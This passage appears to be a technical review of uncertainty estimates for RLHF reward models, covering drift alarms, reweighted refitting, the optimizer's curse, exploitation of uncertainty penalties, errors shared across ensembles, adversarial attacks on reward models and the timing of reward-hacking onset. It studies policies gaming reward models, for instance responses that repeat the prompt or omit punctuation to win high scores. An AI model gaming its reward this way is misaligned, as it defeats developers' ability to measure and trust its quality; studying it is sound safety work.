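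Because the alarm detects a shift and not an error, it makes sense to measure the reward model's error rate before abandoning a run. Labeling 100 random pairs from the current policy does this directly. The estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points if the true rate is 10 percent, and 4 points if it is 20 percent. That is usually precise enough to tell whether the reward model is still accurate enough to use. The sample has to be random because labeling only the flagged pairs would measure the error rate on those pairs, not the overall rate.

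For retraining, however, the flagged pairs are the more informative ones. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain comparisons to human annotators and adding the results to the training data. In the two-feature model, suppose people compare 20 pairs of responses that differ only by three units of tables, and their choices split evenly. Each pair adds 0.25 × 3² to the second diagonal entry of H, which grows from 1 to 46. The error bar on the table-filled response (1, 3) falls from 3.0 to 0.5, and the gate can let tables through again. The error bar will shrink just as much if the annotators share a bias toward tables.

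### Retraining on the old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to repair the reward model without any new labels. After a period of training, it refits the reward model to the original comparisons but gives each one the weight

[π(winner) · π(loser)] / [π₀(winner) · π₀(loser)],

so that comparisons resembling what the current policy writes count for more. It then continues training the policy against the new reward model and measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. The whole cycle runs two or three times.

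On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary 62.9 percent of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6 percent after three rounds of the method, averaged over three seeds. The rate rose from 80.5 to 89.6 percent with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and from 57.0 to 70.4 percent when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge. Gains on a chatbot task were only 3 or 4 points.

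The weights probably contribute little to the improvement. They are products of two likelihood ratios, so they vary even more than the conformal weights, and the paper reduces this variation by raising them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that has become a million times as likely then gets at most 1.4 percent more weight than before, so the corrected reward model trains on nearly the same data as the original.

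The paper's single-seed ablation supports the same conclusion. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6 percent. Changing only the reference policy for the KL penalty, while keeping the first reward model, raised this to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two rounds and 71.7 percent with three. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the policy move further, which would be surprising if the original reward model had already become useless. The remaining 1 to 4 points may come from the weights, the extra round, or chance. Reweighting also can't add evidence about behavior absent from the old comparisons.

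### Keeping to familiar prompts

Developers can also filter the policy's prompts before training begins. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unfamiliar to their reward model often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only a subset of the prompts from the reward model's own 82,000 training comparisons. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, whose answers could be checked with exact rules in later stages of training. In an early experiment, including the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, by 2 percent.

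This precaution takes few resources, and it worked well enough for the team to train without any KL penalty. However, their reward model had 72 billion parameters, and they report that large reward models handle unfamiliar responses better, so the precaution might not have worked as well with a smaller one. They say they observed the instability but give measurements only for the mathematics result.

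Restricting prompts also controls only half of the reward model's input, since a policy can still write unusual responses to familiar prompts. LeVine and colleagues found shifted responses more harmful than shifted prompts. The restriction may even make unusual responses harder to detect with a posterior over the reward model's weights, because the training comparisons have already narrowed the error bars on those prompts.

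With a posterior, developers could keep some new prompts instead of excluding them all. They could sample a few responses to each prompt from the starting policy and keep the prompts on which the reward differences have narrow error bars. They would have to repeat the check during training, because the policy will later write different responses from those checked at the start.

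## What happens when the policy optimizes against the uncertainty estimate

An error bar can be right on average but badly wrong for the responses that optimization selects. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds an independent standard normal error. An error bar of 1 is then correct, and the true quality is within 1.64 of the score for 90 percent of all responses.

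The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses scores about 4.6 on average, because the scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes about 2.3 points on average. The 90 percent interval contains the selected response's true quality only about 19 percent of the time, even though the reward model and its error bar haven't changed.

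Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. It therefore grows if a policy's responses become more alike in quality during training. If quality had a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would score 3.6, of which 2.9 points would be error.

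### The Bayesian reply

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with its posterior mean. In the example, with the right prior, the posterior mean is half the original score and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. The winner's estimated quality is then 2.3, which is correct on average, and the 90 percent interval contains the true quality 90 percent of the time. Both results would still hold if the winner were the best of a million.

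Selection doesn't change the average quality of responses with a given score, because it depends only on the scores. Responses that score 4.6 have an average quality of 2.3, whether or not they are selected. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for product experiments at Meta. Selection multiplies the joint probability of an effect and its estimate by some factor, and it multiplies the probability of the estimate by the same factor. The posterior is the first probability divided by the second, so the factor cancels.

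The argument extends to reinforcement learning, because a policy that trains only on the reward model's scores gets no information about the gold reward beyond what the comparisons contained. If the prior and likelihood were right and the posterior exact, no amount of optimization would make the error bars too narrow on average.

But that average covers all the gold rewards possible under the prior, and a developer has only one. Mudd and colleagues give a related exception. If a company tests one product change many times and keeps only the favorable results, the posterior does need a correction for selection. A reward model's errors are similar in that they all come from one set of weights. If tables actually make answers worse, the reward model may overrate every table-filled answer, and it doesn't help the developer that the model would have underrated those answers under other possible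 gold rewards.

The reply also holds only if the variances are right. Suppose the posterior is computed with an error standard deviation of 0.5 when the true value is 1. The posterior mean is then 80 percent of each score, which puts the winner's quality at 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Winners' true quality averages 2.3, about three of those standard deviations lower. The posterior's 90 percent intervals contain the true quality of 63 percent of all responses but only 19 percent of winners, so a test on unselected responses would show a problem but greatly understate it.

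In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, ordinary Bayesian shrinkage stayed unbiased after selection when the prior was correct. It did worse when the prior mean was wrong, when true effects had heavier tails than the prior allowed, or when selection also used a second metric that the analysis ignored. With the heaviest tails, it was worse than no shrinkage because it shrank real successes too much. Their remedy is to shrink extreme estimates less. On 167 experiments that Meta later repeated, this reduced the average error by 21 percent relative to raw estimates, compared with 12 percent for ordinary shrinkage.

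Reward models may need the opposite correction, because an extreme reward is often an error that the policy has found, while an extreme result in a product experiment can be a real success. The product-experiment estimator, with a prior variance of 1, would shrink the winning score of 4.6 to about 3.9, which is even further above the true average of 2.3 than the miscalibrated posterior's estimate. The right amount of shrinkage depends on whether quality or error has the heavier tail, and ordinary responses provide few examples of either extreme. A posterior with a misspecified likelihood, such as one that treats biased labels as unbiased, has no such guarantee.

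### Where a penalty sends the search

When developers subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward, a response can get a high reward because it is good, because the error in its score is in its favor, or because its error bar is too narrow. Suppose that for 98 percent of responses, the error has a standard deviation of 1 and the error bar is correct. For the other 2 percent, the error has a standard deviation of 5, but only half of them have the correct error bar of 5, and the rest have an error bar of 1. Intervals of 1.64 error bars on either side of the score would still contain the true quality of 89 percent of responses, compared with 90 percent if every error bar were correct, so an ordinary calibration test would show almost nothing wrong.

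The table shows which responses win when a developer picks the best of 1,000 by score minus k error bars.

| k | Error 1, bar 1 | Error 5, bar 5 | Error 5, bar 1 | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 49% | 49% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 75% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 16% | Under 1% | 84% | 0.65 |

The penalty works as intended on responses with accurate error bars and slightly improves the average result. But it raises the share of winners that have hidden errors from about half to 84 percent. If every error bar had been accurate, the strong penalty would have raised the winner's average quality to about 2.3. Bayesian shrinkage has the same weakness. Winners with hidden errors typically score about 8.6, and shrinkage based on their stated error bars would reduce that to 4.3, still far above their average quality of 0.3.

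Reinforcement learning can exploit the same gap. In the earlier example of feature collapse, a network that encoded repetition as detail gave a repetitive response a reward of 3.8 and an error bar of 0.87, instead of 0.95 and 3.0. With a KL weight of 1 and no penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of such a response by a factor 17 times as large as for a response whose repetition the network encodes correctly. With the standard deviation rule and k = 1, that ratio rises to about 150. The penalty suppresses repetition that the network encodes correctly, so the repetition that remains is mostly the kind it encodes as detail.

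Hahami and colleagues note that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty. The penalty also makes it harder to check whether it does. When Coste and colleagues penalized variance, the variance across ensemble members rose only slightly during training. We would expect low variance if the policy stayed where the reward models were reliable, but also if it had found errors they all shared. Coste and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had a gold reward. A developer without one would have to monitor the run with a signal the policy isn't optimizing.

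A penalized reward can also fail without this kind of exploitation. Yu and colleagues' penalized selection lost accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard as the number of attempts grew, but selection by the penalty alone lost very little. The more likely explanation is therefore that the penalty had too little weight relative to a misleading reward.

### Errors that every ensemble member shares

For ensembles, we can work out exactly which errors the spread misses. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the ensemble's average error and the expected variance among its members are

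average error: σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

disagreement: σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

As the correlation rises, the average error grows and the disagreement shrinks. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and five members, the average error has a variance of 0.6, and adding members cannot reduce it below 0.5.

Selecting responses by their average score doesn't expose the error that ensemble members share. If the errors are Gaussian and all pairs of members are equally correlated, the members' disagreement about a response is independent of their average score. When quality has a variance of 1, the response that this five-member ensemble scores highest out of 1,000 is overrated by about 1.5 points, yet the members' expected disagreement about it is the same as for a randomly chosen response. Real reward models are less extreme because their individual errors are larger on some responses than on others, which is probably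 why disagreement grew in Coste and colleagues' ensemble when the policy optimized the mean reward.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared error. If every response's quality were lower by some amount and every member's error higher by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases. The same limit applies to samples from a weight posterior, since an error present in every sample does not add to their spread.

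Their bound on the average overestimate for the winner of n candidates is more reassuring. It grows like √(log n), so going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises it by only 41 percent. However, it assumes that error tails are no heavier than Gaussian. A version for searches that adapt to earlier scores also requires the errors to stay calibrated after every step. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that this can fail when a policy trains against the reward model.

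Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models were small. They used five reward models to choose among up to 32 answers to each grade-school math problem, and held out 120 problems for testing. Choosing by the average score gave a correct answer to 10.0 percent of the held-out problems, and choosing by the penalized score gave one to 10.8 percent, a difference of one problem. Using all five models instead of one did reduce how much the chosen answer was overrated. In another test, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share.

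Eisenstein and colleagues had studied shared errors on human preference data in 2023. Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members are too similar when they share a pretrained model. To test this, the team pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. They could then build some ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

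On familiar data, all 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model scored those responses much higher than models with different pretraining did, so an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds would have understated the error.

In best-of-n summarization with the largest of the three reward model sizes, a larger evaluator model preferred the summaries selected by a single reward model over the starting policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble of reward models fine-tuned with different seeds and 90 percent for an ensemble pretrained with different seeds. Subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean score was little better than using the mean alone. In reinforcement learning, the reward assigned by the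 evaluator eventually fell for many single models and fine-tuning ensembles, but for pretraining ensembles it fell only at the smallest size. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference judgments as the reward models, and PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on them, detected more overoptimization.

The reward models in the ensemble shared errors even when their pretraining differed. When policies were trained for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50 percent with the ensemble and with three of its members, compared with about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer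 mistakes. The members consistently scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty on disagreement could not have prevented them.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved to a region where every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved a related result: as an ensemble whose members share a bias grows, the resulting policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased average reward.

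### Training on the disagreements

Instead of steering the policy away from disagreement, developers can search for it and use what they find as training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to maximize

r₁ − λr₂, as long as r₁ exceeds a threshold for the prompt,

where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is another reward model and λ is larger than 1. The threshold is r₁'s average score for the starting policy's responses, so the attacker looks for responses that r₁ rates as better than usual and r₂ rates as very bad.

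In a test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, an attack counted as a success only if the proxy rated the response above average while the gold model rated it nearly two standard deviations below average. The attack succeeded on all 128 held-out prompts. A policy trained against the proxy in the ordinary way, for three times the best number of steps, met the same standard on about 1 percent of them, and its responses often had only minor faults, such as excessive formatting. Ordinary optimization therefore rarely reached the failures that disagreement is good at finding, at least over this length of training.

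The attack also worked on three leading open reward models. Human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Few of the attacks transferred between reward models, so they are the kind of error an ensemble can catch.

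Bukharin and colleagues then measured the correlation between disagreement and gold reward, which was −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary responses and −0.70 on the attacker's responses. They conclude that large disagreements indicate poor quality while small ones are mostly noise, so penalizing disagreement throughout training is not ideal. This favors a gate with a high threshold over a penalty on every response.

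However, the correlation of −0.70 may overstate how useful the signal is. The attacker keeps r₁ high and pushes r₂ down, so large disagreement on its responses mostly reflects a low r₂ score. The result may show only that a second reward model can recognize bad answers designed to fool the first. In an ordinary run, developers would not know which reward model was wrong, and some disagreements would involve good answers that one model underrated.

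To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary responses, labeled the attacks as rejected and retrained the model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against standard ones. They also did at least as well as policies trained on an ensemble's mean, with or without a penalty. The peak gold reward improved only slightly. The procedure took about three times as much computation as standard RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse.

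These results are good evidence that disagreement can locate real errors, but weaker evidence about the errors that remain. As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, an attack that looks for disagreement misses any bad response that both reward models rate highly. Its eventual failure therefore does not show that the reward model is safe to optimize. A policy penalized for uncertainty has an incentive to produce responses with high rewards and narrow error bars, so a more demanding test would search for responses of this kind that have low gold rewards.

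### Whether the warning comes before the fall

A drift alarm is most useful if uncertainty rises before the gold reward peaks, which is possible in principle. In a version of the earlier example with standard normal quality, 99 percent of responses have an error of 1, 1 percent have an error of 5, and every error bar is correct. A developer selects by score, with no penalty for uncertainty. As n grows, the winner's average quality rises to about 1.5 near n = 90, then falls to 0.65 by n = 1,000. The share of winners with wide error bars rises from 1 percent without selection to 3 percent at n = 10 and about 20 percent at the peak. An alarm that counted wide error bars in large batches could therefore go off well before the decline.

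If those same responses had error bars of 1, the quality curve would be identical, but the alarm would never go off. The alarm's timing therefore depends on whether the error bars are accurate in the region that optimization reaches.

No one seems to have tracked both a weight posterior's error bars and the gold reward throughout a training run from 2025 or 2026 and reported which changed first. Several experiments come close. Eisenstein and colleagues checked every 2,000 steps how well their reward models agreed on the ranking of a policy's summaries. Agreement fell during training, especially under a weak KL penalty. But they compared quality across policies trained to convergence with different KL weights, so their results do not show whether agreement or quality changed first.

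*Pessimism's Paradox* recorded an ensemble's standard deviation and the policy's accuracy on math problems during the same runs. It reports when hacking began only as "earliest", "middle" and "latest". It defines the start by a threshold calculated from the gaps between proxy reward and accuracy in the completed runs, so a developer could not have applied it during training. The paper also correlates uncertainty with its unreliable measure of the gap, but it doesn't give the numbers, and because it compares the two at the same step, they would not show whether uncertainty rises before the gap does.

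Miao and colleagues tracked the share of outliers during training and interpret distance from the starting policy's features as epistemic uncertainty. They argue that this distance limits how wrong a linear reward can be about a response, if its errors on the starting policy's responses are small. An early warning from this measure would be useful to developers, but it would not show that a posterior fitted to the comparisons gives the same warning.

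Even if an alarm gives clear advance warning in one run, developers might not know how much warning to expect in the next. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. A higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean an earlier onset, and a policy that rarely hacked at first could discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times under different training recipes. Because even repeated runs of one recipe can differ, *SimHack* treats onset as a probability distribution. Developers would need to treat an alarm's lead time the same way, running each recipe several times and counting the runs in which the warning came too late.
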